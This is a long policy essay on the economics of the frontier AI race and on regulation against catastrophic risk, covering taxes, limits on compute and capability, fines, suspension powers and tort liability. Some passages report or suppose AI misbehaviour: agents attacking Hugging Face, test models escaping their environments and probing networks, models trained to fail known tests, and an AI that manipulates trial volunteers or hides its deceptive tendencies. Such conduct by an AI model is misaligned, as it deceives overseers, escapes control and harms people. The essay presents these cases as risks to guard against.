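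*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the danger of doom can turn the race into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to pause if the other does. A side that builds while the other pauses could gain W by winning or lose D to doom. Pausing is therefore better when the chance of doom exceeds W / (W + D), which is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, have both put the risk at 10% or more.

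The argument is weaker for companies than for people. The example firm's owners would gain $500 billion by winning and can lose at most $1 trillion, so their threshold is one in three. An executive who also counts the lives of his family should have a far lower threshold, so whether the race is a stag hunt may depend on whether the owners or the executive decides. Even in a stag hunt, both sides will race if each expects the other to. According to the essay, the hard part is verification.

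*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its "suicide region", rivals deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and the region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what each developer believes about its rival. A firm that is sure its rival will build AGI cannot escape the catastrophe by abstaining, so the danger gives it little reason to stop, whereas the same danger gives a firm that trusts its rival to pause a strong reason to pause as well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing is partly self-fulfilling because it makes opponents more likely to race.

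An agreement may also be easier to sustain early, before capabilities run far ahead of safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities can exceed what safety research can handle. Firms that are level with each other pause while the gap between capabilities and safety research is small, but race once it is large. Faster safety research doesn't solve the problem, since even when it advances almost as quickly as capabilities can, there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race.

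### Customers who pay for safety

Competition can also encourage safety if customers will pay for it. In Tsoy's model, the provider has some reason to prevent accidents even though its business customers bear the cost, because it can charge them more for a safer AI model.

Suppose extra safety training costs $60 million and saves each of 100 customers $1 million. If the provider captures half of the saving through its fees, it receives $50 million and won't invest. With 200 such customers, it would receive $100 million for the same training and would invest. Tsoy finds that the provider also invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each unit of use. Tougher competition among the customers can lower investment in safety, because it reduces the profits that pay for it.

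This model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether customer demand for safety would persist in a race between developers. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, expects that developers' business strategies could raise or lower customers' demand for safety. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but very little to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, because nearly all of that harm would fall on others.

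Customers may still buy some protection against catastrophe without meaning to. A company that lets AI agents work on its computers wants them to stay within their permissions, and the techniques that ensure this might also help keep a more dangerous system under control. Customer demand is a good reason for regulators to leave ordinary errors partly to the market and concentrate on the harms that no customer will pay to prevent.

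### What could slow the race

Having fewer firms at the frontier lowers the danger in Gan's calculations, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. But Polborn's earlier model supports the opposite conclusion. A merger is also hard to undo, and it would raise prices and make the economy more exposed to the faults of a single model. The evidence is too thin to justify merging developers for safety, but it gives governments a reason to be wary of subsidising new entrants to the frontier simply to increase competition.

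Limiting computing power is a gamble on its own, because regulators do not know whether the industry is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring a policy in which the government both limits the number of competitors and supports them so that they can afford safety as well as new capabilities. This policy would be hard to defend in public, since it amounts to subsidising a protected group of very large companies.

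A *binding commitment* by one developer works well if its rivals respond by slowing down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect. Gan finds that when one of N labs slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab keeps if it survives without winning. The example firm's prize is half its worth. With one rival the threshold is zero, so the rival would slow down, but with two rivals the threshold is three and both would speed up. In Gan's main calculations, rivals partly match a larger slowdown, but one lab's restraint still achieves much less than a common rule.

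A *cautious public developer* would put safety ahead of speed and might encourage private firms to do the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help too, in some circumstances. But a public developer would affect the race only if it were a serious competitor, which would require spending on the scale of the largest companies. A government that had spent so much might find it difficult to let a private firm win.

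*Agreed pacing* addresses the problem most directly, because a common speed limit removes the advantage of ignoring the problem. Gan's 12-month version cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A rule about safety alone does less than it might seem to, because labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only to 54%.

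Outsiders must be able to check any limit on speed, since each lab would gain by breaking it while the others complied. Computing power is easier to observe than ideas, but a lab that finds a more efficient way to train its models can move faster without using more chips. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break away, less stable.

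In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, a lab could publish late or hold back its best ideas, and foreign rivals would read everything that was published.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The race models predict this, because a firm without a clear lead has the most to lose by pausing.

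OpenAI has paused training twice. In August, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest models, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it stopped training its most capable models after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without a legal requirement. But they came after visible failures of its own systems, when continuing could have damaged the company as well as the public, so they are weak evidence that a firm would pause over a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment.

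Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for broader measures: independent evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Neither company committed to slowing down on its own. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat.

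Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month. It provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each signatory still gains as much as before by going faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already found little evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

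### The antitrust objection

A private agreement between developers to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and rivals who jointly delay their products resemble a cartel. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful must take the argument to Congress.

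There is good reason for this strictness. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research arrangement to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled before trial. AI developers could likewise agree to delay costly safety features, or to hold back cheaper, harmless products.

The antitrust objection applies only to private agreements. If Congress limits how fast developers can move, or lets a regulator do so, a developer that complies is obeying the law and needs no agreement with its rivals. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. Developers can make some agreements without special permission. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common safety standard against any harm to competition, so an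 agreement on how to test models carries much less legal risk than one on when to release them.

Government approval doesn't guarantee that the pace is right. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' combined payoff and leaves out both the benefits to consumers and the harm to anyone outside the industry. An authority that accepted whatever pace the developers proposed could therefore be enforcing a cartel's choice. It would need its own estimate of how much the public loses from each month of delay and how much danger that delay removes.

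## Taxes and direct rules

A government with an estimate of the danger can use it to charge developers for the risk they create and let them decide how to respond, or to limit what they are allowed to do. Economists usually start with the charge, known as a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others.

### A tax on the example firm

For a yearly risk of catastrophe, the tax is:

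T = p × (H − L)

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe, H is the total harm, and L is the part the firm would already bear through court damages or the loss of its own value. Subtracting L keeps the firm from paying twice for the same harm.

The example firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its owners already stand to lose $1 trillion. The tax is therefore 1/1,000 of the remaining $9 trillion, or $9 billion a year. Adopting the safety measure halves the chance of harm, which cuts the tax by $4.5 billion and the owners' own expected loss by $0.5 billion. The owners save $5 billion in total and the measure costs $3 billion, so they adopt it. Their net gain of $2 billion equals society's.

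The government doesn't need to know what the measure costs, or even that it exists. If the firm's engineers find a cheaper way to halve the risk, the firm will use that instead.

The tax has this effect only because it falls when the firm becomes safer. Lawmakers have proposed heavy taxes on AI companies (Mother Jones, *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action*, 2026), but a tax on revenue would not change the firm's decision, for the same reason that a flat charge would not. A tax on computing power could make things worse, because testing and safety training also use computing power. A 10% tax would raise the cost of a safety measure that consisted entirely of computing from $3 billion to $3.3 billion. Such a tax might still slow the training of larger models, but it would give a developer no reason to choose the safer of two models of the same size.

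The regulator's estimate of p also has to be roughly right. The table shows what happens when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

| Regulator's estimate | Tax without the measure | Tax with the measure | Most the owners would pay for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.9 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.95 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | $5 billion |
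| 1 in 100 | $90 billion | $45 billion | $45.5 billion |

With the low estimate, the owners turn down a $3 billion measure that society should want. With the high estimate, they would spend up to $45.5 billion a year on a precaution worth $5 billion, unless the tax drove them out of business first. Smaller errors matter less, since the owners still adopt the $3 billion measure as long as the regulator's estimate is at least 5.6 in 10,000, a little over half the true figure.

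Competition raises the tax needed. In the race described earlier, the measure also costs the owners $10 billion in lost chances of winning the prize, so they would adopt it only if it cut their tax by more than $12.5 billion. That would take a tax of more than $25 billion a year, nearly three times the harm that the firm doesn't already bear. If every developer faced a tax that high, all would adopt the measure and none would fall behind. But to set the rate, the regulator would have to know both how dangerous each developer's models are and how much that developer values a lead.

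### When the developer doubts the danger

A tax can fail even when the regulator's estimate is right, because the developer may not believe it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release a product to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. Nobody knows how harmful the product is. The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

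In an invented example, a product would bring $100 billion of benefit in each of two years, and the developer could collect all of it through the price. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the product is harmful, while the developer thinks the chance is 2%. If harmful, the product would do $1 trillion of damage in each year that everyone used it. A first-year trial on 1% of users would show whether it is harmful.

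The regulator estimates that an immediate full release would do $200 billion of expected harm and bring $100 billion of benefit in the first year. The trial would do $2 billion of expected harm and bring $1 billion of benefit, a net cost of $1 billion, but it would give an 80% chance of learning that the product is safe and gaining $100 billion in the second year. The regulator therefore wants a trial first.

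Now suppose the government taxes realised harm, so that the developer pays for whatever damage occurs. This would work perfectly if the developer agreed with the regulator about the odds, because its expected profit would then equal society's expected gain. But the developer expects a first-year bill of only $20 billion (2% of $1 trillion), so it expects to make $80 billion by releasing the product to everyone immediately, and does so.

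The government could instead tax expected harm, charging in advance based on its own estimate. A full release in the first year would then cost the developer $200 billion and the trial $2 billion, so it would choose a trial, but a larger one than the regulator wants. In the model, larger trials are more likely to produce useful information, and the developer values that information more than the regulator does because it thinks there is a 98% chance that the results will let it sell the product. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more than pessimists, but it can't tell them apart, and if it asked, every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

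The tax on expected harm is much less flawed than the tax on realised harm, because it prevents the premature release and gets only the size of the trial wrong. It would also work on the example firm, since the measure would cut the owners' tax by $4.5 billion even if they thought the risk was a tenth of the regulator's estimate.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose direct control in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer can release the product to everyone immediately. If the expected harm is too great, it allows only a trial and caps the number of users at the point where the information from one more user is no longer worth the expected harm. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants a trial at least that large and will run the largest one allowed. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what any developer believes.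 Once the trial results are public, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

The best tax for the second stage is a form of approval, because it is zero if the product is worth releasing and takes the whole price if it isn't. Direct control also works when developers have limited liability, whereas a tax on realised harm becomes less effective.

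Such trials have precedents. Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 financial regulators that let firms test new products on limited groups of customers. They also cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit the release of its Claude Mythos model, which shows that a developer will sometimes run such a trial voluntarily.

The result depends on defining the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong about the danger by a factor of ten, both the limit on the trial and the final decision will be wrong too. The two-stage rule deals with disagreement between the developer and the regulator, but it can't make up for the regulator's ignorance of the danger.

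A trial must also be able to reveal the danger. It might well show that a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, but a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly not happen during the trial. In the economic model, harm also grows with the number of users, whereas a frontier AI system could do damage before it has any. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the industry's recent safety lapses include test models that escaped their closed environments and probed outside networks. If a developer plans to publish the weights, there can be no second stage, so the regulator should either approve the release or forbid it.

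### Prices against quantities

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares charges and limits when a regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs firms to comply. A charge fixes what firms pay for each unit of harm but leaves the amount of harm uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount of harm but leaves the cost of compliance uncertain.

Suppose the regulator wants a developer to test its model for longer. It expects the tenth week of testing to cost $10 million and each week to cost $1 million more than the one before, but the actual cost could be $4 million higher or lower for every week. The tenth week also prevents $10 million of harm, so the regulator considers either a charge that falls by $10 million for each week of testing or a rule that requires ten weeks. Under the charge, the developer tests for six weeks if costs are high and 14 weeks if they are low. Under the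 rule, it tests for ten weeks either way.

Which policy is better depends on how much the missing weeks matter. The table shows each policy's average loss relative to what a regulator who knew the true costs could achieve.

| Harm prevented by one more week of testing | Loss under the charge | Loss under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million at week 6, $8 million at week 14 | $1.3 million | $5.3 million |
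| $18 million at week 6, $2 million at week 14 | $10.7 million | $2.7 million |

In the upper row, it hardly matters whether the developer tests for six weeks or 14, so it makes sense to let it test less when testing is expensive. In the lower row, harm rises steeply as testing falls short, and the money saved by stopping at six weeks doesn't make up for it. Weitzman's general result is:

advantage of the charge = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

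Here c is how quickly the cost of each extra week rises, b is how quickly the harm prevented by each extra week falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs. In the example, c is 1 and σ² is 16, while b is 0.5 in the upper row and 2 in the lower one. The charge is therefore better by $4 million in the upper row and worse by $8 million in the lower one.

Harm from frontier AI could rise very steeply as models become more capable. A model slightly too weak to help an amateur make a virus may do little damage, while a slightly stronger one could do an enormous amount. This favours a limit over a tax if the regulator knows roughly where the danger begins. If it could begin anywhere within a wide range of capability, the expected harm rises gradually across that range, and the case for a limit is weaker. That case is therefore stronger for a specific danger that experts can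 test for, such as help with biological weapons, than for a general fear of losing control of AI.

Weitzman's comparison also doesn't help with the largest unknown, which is the harm itself. It concerns errors about the cost of precautions. An error about the harm makes a charge and a limit worse by the same amount, unless it is correlated with the error about costs.

### What a limit would measure

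*Computing power* is relatively easy to count. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the count includes later fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by stopping just short of the threshold and fine-tuning the model afterwards. It can still stay under the threshold by finding a more efficient training method or by training a small model on a large model's answers.

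A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same figure in a 2025 bill that would require federal testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but only Congress could put it into effect. If Congress acted slowly, a dangerous model could remain exempt for years because its developer had trained it efficiently enough to stay under the threshold.

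New York lawmakers have proposed a second law, RAISE Act 2.0, that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A spending test is harder to escape through more efficient training, though a developer might label some of that spending as something else. These thresholds determine which companies a law covers, but they do not stop anyone from training a larger model. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the proposal could also limit the computing resources that AI companies use, which might stop them from training larger models.

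*Measured capability* is closer to the danger. A regulator could forbid the release of any model that can guide an amateur through producing a virus. But a developer that wants to pass has reason to test half-heartedly, perhaps without the tools or time that a determined attacker would have. It could also train the model to fail the known test questions while keeping most of the underlying knowledge. Secret questions and outside testers would make such evasion harder. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for some classified tests and would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

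*Release* is the easiest of these to observe, since a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. But it can use the model internally for months, or release it to millions of people and call that a trial. New York partly addresses internal use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it creates, with quarterly deadlines under current guidance. The state will at least have the developer's own account of the danger before the public can use the model, but the summaries don't limit how the developer uses the model internally.

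### Fines in Europe and New York

The European Union has the largest fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The fine must reflect how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

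So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

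New York's legislature weakened the state's frontier AI law before it could take effect. According to Orrick (2026), the version that the governor first signed prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature's amendments removed the prohibition and a requirement for annual outside audits. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

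Another section of the law, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to share the running costs of the office that administers the law. That charge pays for supervision, but developers can't reduce it by making their models safer.

The example firm's owners avoid a net loss of $2.5 billion a year by refusing the safety measure. Even a fine they were certain to face every year would have to exceed that amount to change their minds.

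| Rule | Maximum fine | Compared with $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.04% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.12% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), later violation lasting a full year | $1.1 billion | 44% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | Enough if turnover exceeds $83 billion |

If the firm had a 50% chance of being caught, its turnover would have to exceed $167 billion for the European fine to persuade it to adopt the measure. In a race, where refusing the measure saves the owners $12.5 billion, even a fine that was certain to be imposed would be enough only if turnover exceeded $417 billion. A fine can cost a company more than the amount it pays, because customers and courts may treat it as evidence of carelessness. But a $3 million penalty is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $3 billion on a precaution.

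The New York fines are also poorly targeted for this purpose. A developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident or breaking its own safety framework. Under the last of these provisions, the example firm would risk a fine for skipping the $3 billion measure only if it had promised the measure in its framework, so developers have some reason to promise less. The fines are better suited to making companies report what they know. Reporting costs far less than $3 billion, and a regulator needs the information before it can do anything else.

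### Power to stop a release

The threat of a suspension can influence a developer far more than these fines can. If a suspension reduced the example firm's value by 1%, the owners would lose $10 billion. A one in four chance of that loss would give an expected loss of $2.5 billion, which equals what they save by refusing the measure when they have no rivals.

The American government has already stopped models this way. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. This shows that the government can act quickly. But export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, so the episode doesn't show that the government has a sound test for when a model is too dangerous.

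In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it, and the bill would override some state laws.

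Critics have focused on the thresholds. Zeteo, a left-leaning news outlet, wrote that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people at a time. Mother Jones objected that the government couldn't regulate a model that endangered only a few people. Both go too far. The thresholds apply to the government's power to block a model, and the draft would also require developers to test their models, publish reports and submit to outside evaluation. But under the draft, the government couldn't block a model for smaller harms, or for large harms outside the three categories, such as fraud.

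The word "imminent" in the draft is a bigger obstacle to preventing a catastrophe than the $1 billion threshold. The example firm's possible harm is 10,000 times that threshold, and even its expected harm of $10 billion a year is ten times the threshold. But a judge might well decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance over the next year is not imminent. The draft could then be used to stop a model that was about to cause a disaster, but not one whose risk was much too high without being imminent, which is the case the economic argument is about. A test that multiplied the probability of harm by its size would cover both, though a judge would have to rely on a disputed estimate of the probability.

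Anthropic has an interest in how hard it is to suspend its models, which is a reason to read the draft closely but not to dismiss it. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The News International says the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

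### The risk of acting too early

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, are sceptical of both taxes and early restrictions. They argue that the harm from AI is harder to tax than a factory's pollution because it changes as the technology develops. The EU's original AI proposal, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They add that limiting model size might prevent safety improvements, because they see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to control and understand.

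Their historical warning comes from nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the American regulator accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency.

This is a strong argument against writing a particular safety technique or a permanent computing limit into law. It is less persuasive against a rule that sets an acceptable level of risk and lets developers choose how to meet it, and Bryan and Teodoridis prefer rules about goals to rules about methods. They would restrict developers in advance only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. For everything else, they find more support in economic theory for making firms pay after harm occurs.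 That approach works only if the firm takes the danger seriously and has enough money to pay.

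## Liability for harm

Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever injured them, already makes firms pay for harm they cause. Courts don't need to forecast the danger, because they measure the harm after it occurs. Tort law also covers AI developers without a new statute, since everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

### Why the threat of paying makes a firm careful

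The standard economic account comes from Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by a Harvard professor who developed much of the theory. A firm spends x on precautions, which lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × h

In an invented example, a firm's AI agent might break into strangers' computers and do $100 million of damage. The table shows the firm's expected cost, in millions of dollars, for each amount it could spend on testing.

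| Spending on testing | Chance of a break-in | Cost under strict liability | Cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5% | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 2% | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1% | 7 | 6 |

Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its costs are the same as society's, so it spends $4 million. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires $4 million of testing, a firm that spends that much owes no damages, so it again spends $4 million.

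Courts need more information to apply negligence than to apply strict liability, which requires a judge to measure only the harm. Under negligence, she must also work out how much care was worthwhile and find out what the firm did, and she can't require a precaution that she has no way to observe.

A negligence rule also does little to stop a firm from taking risks that aren't worth taking. In the table, a careful firm pays $4 million, but its release costs society $6 million because even good testing leaves $2 million in expected harm. If the release earned the firm $5 million, the firm would go ahead and leave society $1 million worse off. Shavell finds that strict liability corrects this because the firm pays for the remaining harm too.

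For frontier AI, the remaining harm may be most of the problem. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so following best practice may not be enough. Under negligence, he expects a developer that ran all the standard tests to escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. He wants courts to make developers strictly liable by treating frontier AI as "abnormally dangerous", like blasting or keeping a tiger.

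Courts may not agree. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply strict liability for such activities to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. Most have also declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, so the sometimes stricter rules of product liability don't apply to it. Developers therefore mainly face negligence claims, which can discourage them from investigating their models' dangers because plaintiffs could use the results against them. A legislature could counter this by requiring them to investigate.

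### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, which is an advantage because they know their own models far better than a regulator does. But a developer can understand a model well and still misjudge its danger. Damages are a charge on realised harm, and Guerreiro and colleagues showed that an optimistic developer largely ignores such charges. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that the firms keenest to release a model will be those that most underestimate its risks. The government may also know things that developers don't, for instance from intelligence about who is trying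 to misuse their models.

Whether a firm can pay for the harm it causes depends on how large the harm is. Trout's work on AI insurance finds that the largest firms could pay $20 billion, which would cover nearly any ordinary accident but only 0.2% of the example firm's $10 trillion catastrophe.

Victims often won't sue. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password and take her savings, she may never learn that AI was involved. When the harm is spread thinly over millions of people, a lawsuit may cost each victim more than she could recover. Weil notes that nobody would be entitled to sue if AI systems interfered with an election.

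Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect everyone all the time. This saving matters much less for a handful of frontier developers than for millions of drivers, since an office to inspect the developers would cost little compared with a single $3 billion safety measure.

Liability therefore suits the ordinary harms of frontier AI fairly well, as long as victims can trace those harms to their source. It fails for catastrophes because the injurer can't pay for the damage, and most proposals to fix liability start with that problem.

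### The judgment-proof problem

If the firm in the table had only $45 million, it could lose no more than that in court. Under strict liability, its cheapest choice would be to spend $2 million on testing instead of $4 million. Under negligence, it would still spend $4 million, because that would remove the threat of damages. Shavell finds that negligence generally preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability when a firm is moderately short of money, but not when it is severely short.

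The example firm's owners have $1 trillion at stake, only a sixth of what they would need at stake for the measure to be worth buying under strict liability. Even if the law let a careful firm keep its whole value after a catastrophe, they would need $3 trillion at stake.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The example firm could pay the full cost of the hurricane but only a sixteenth of the cost of the pandemic.

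Economists have several general remedies. One is a Pigouvian tax equal to the expected harm, which a firm can often afford even when it couldn't pay for the actual harm. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 creates a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. It can't pay the $1 million, but it can pay a $10,000 tax. He also suggests holding liable a richer party that has some control over the injurer, such as a parent company or a lender. A frontier developer's largest investors might fit that description, though few of them could pay trillions of dollars either.

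### Charging for the near miss

Weil's solution keeps the lawsuit but makes the company pay before a catastrophe happens. No court could collect damages after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible. But the same dangerous behaviour might show up first in a smaller incident. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. A more capable system might have hidden its tendency to deceive until it could do far more damage.

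The injured volunteers could sue for their own losses. Weil would add punitive damages (money beyond compensation) for the uninsurable risk the developer took by training and releasing the system. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil describes this as a way to "pull forward" liability that nobody could collect later.

The award per incident would be:

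award = uncovered expected harm per year / yearly chance of an incident

For the example firm, the uncovered harm is the same $9 billion a year that the Pigouvian tax would charge. If the yearly chance of a smaller, compensable incident is 10%, the award should be $90 billion. If the safety measure halves both risks, it saves the owners $5 billion a year, as it did under the tax, so they buy it.

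The developer pays an award only if an incident occurs, whereas it would pay the tax every year. The award has another advantage if the developer doubts that a catastrophe will ever happen. Because the court sets the size of the award, the developer only has to believe that incidents happen, and it may have seen some itself.

Weil stresses that this works only if warning incidents are much more common than catastrophes. The table shows what happens to the example firm when warning incidents are rarer, assuming the measure always halves both risks.

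| Yearly chance of an incident | Award needed | Owners' yearly gain from the measure, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $900 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.1% | $9 trillion | $1 billion |

In the last row, the firm can pay only a ninth of the award, so the owners again refuse the measure unless incidents are at least five times as common as catastrophes. For a bigger catastrophe, incidents would have to be even more common. If the danger were the death of everyone in the United States, at $10 million a life, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would mean an expected harm of $3.4 trillion a year, more than three times the firm's value.

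The other difficulty is that a developer might reduce visible incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If the example firm could halve its visible incidents this way for $1 billion, it would save $4.5 billion a year in expected awards, and society would lose its early warnings. A commenter on the post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised a similar worry. Weil replied that the award should depend heavily on how closely the risk of such incidents and the risk of catastrophe move together. If preventing this type of incident would barely reduce the chance of a catastrophe, the award should be small.

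That is the right principle, but the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, its size, the frequency of incidents and the link between the two risks. A regulator setting a tax needs only the first two. But the court has a real incident to study and can order the developer to hand over documents. Weil accepts that nobody can make such estimates reliably yet and wants safety researchers to develop the methods.

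### Making rivals pay

Friedman would leave the size of the damages unchanged but make more developers responsible for paying them. Under shared residual liability, if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He takes the idea from American state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the claims of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from things like its computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI.

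With three developers like the example firm, victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe could collect at most $3 trillion instead of $1 trillion. More importantly for safety, each developer would lose money through its rivals' mistakes. A measure that halved the risk at one firm would be worth $0.5 billion a year to the owners of each of the three firms.

Suppose such a measure costs $1 billion a year. No firm would buy it alone, but it is worth $1.5 billion to the three firms together, so they have reason to share the cost or require the measure in a joint agreement. Friedman expects firms to share safety techniques, agree on outside audits and perhaps set up a common insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to make clear that such agreements are legal.

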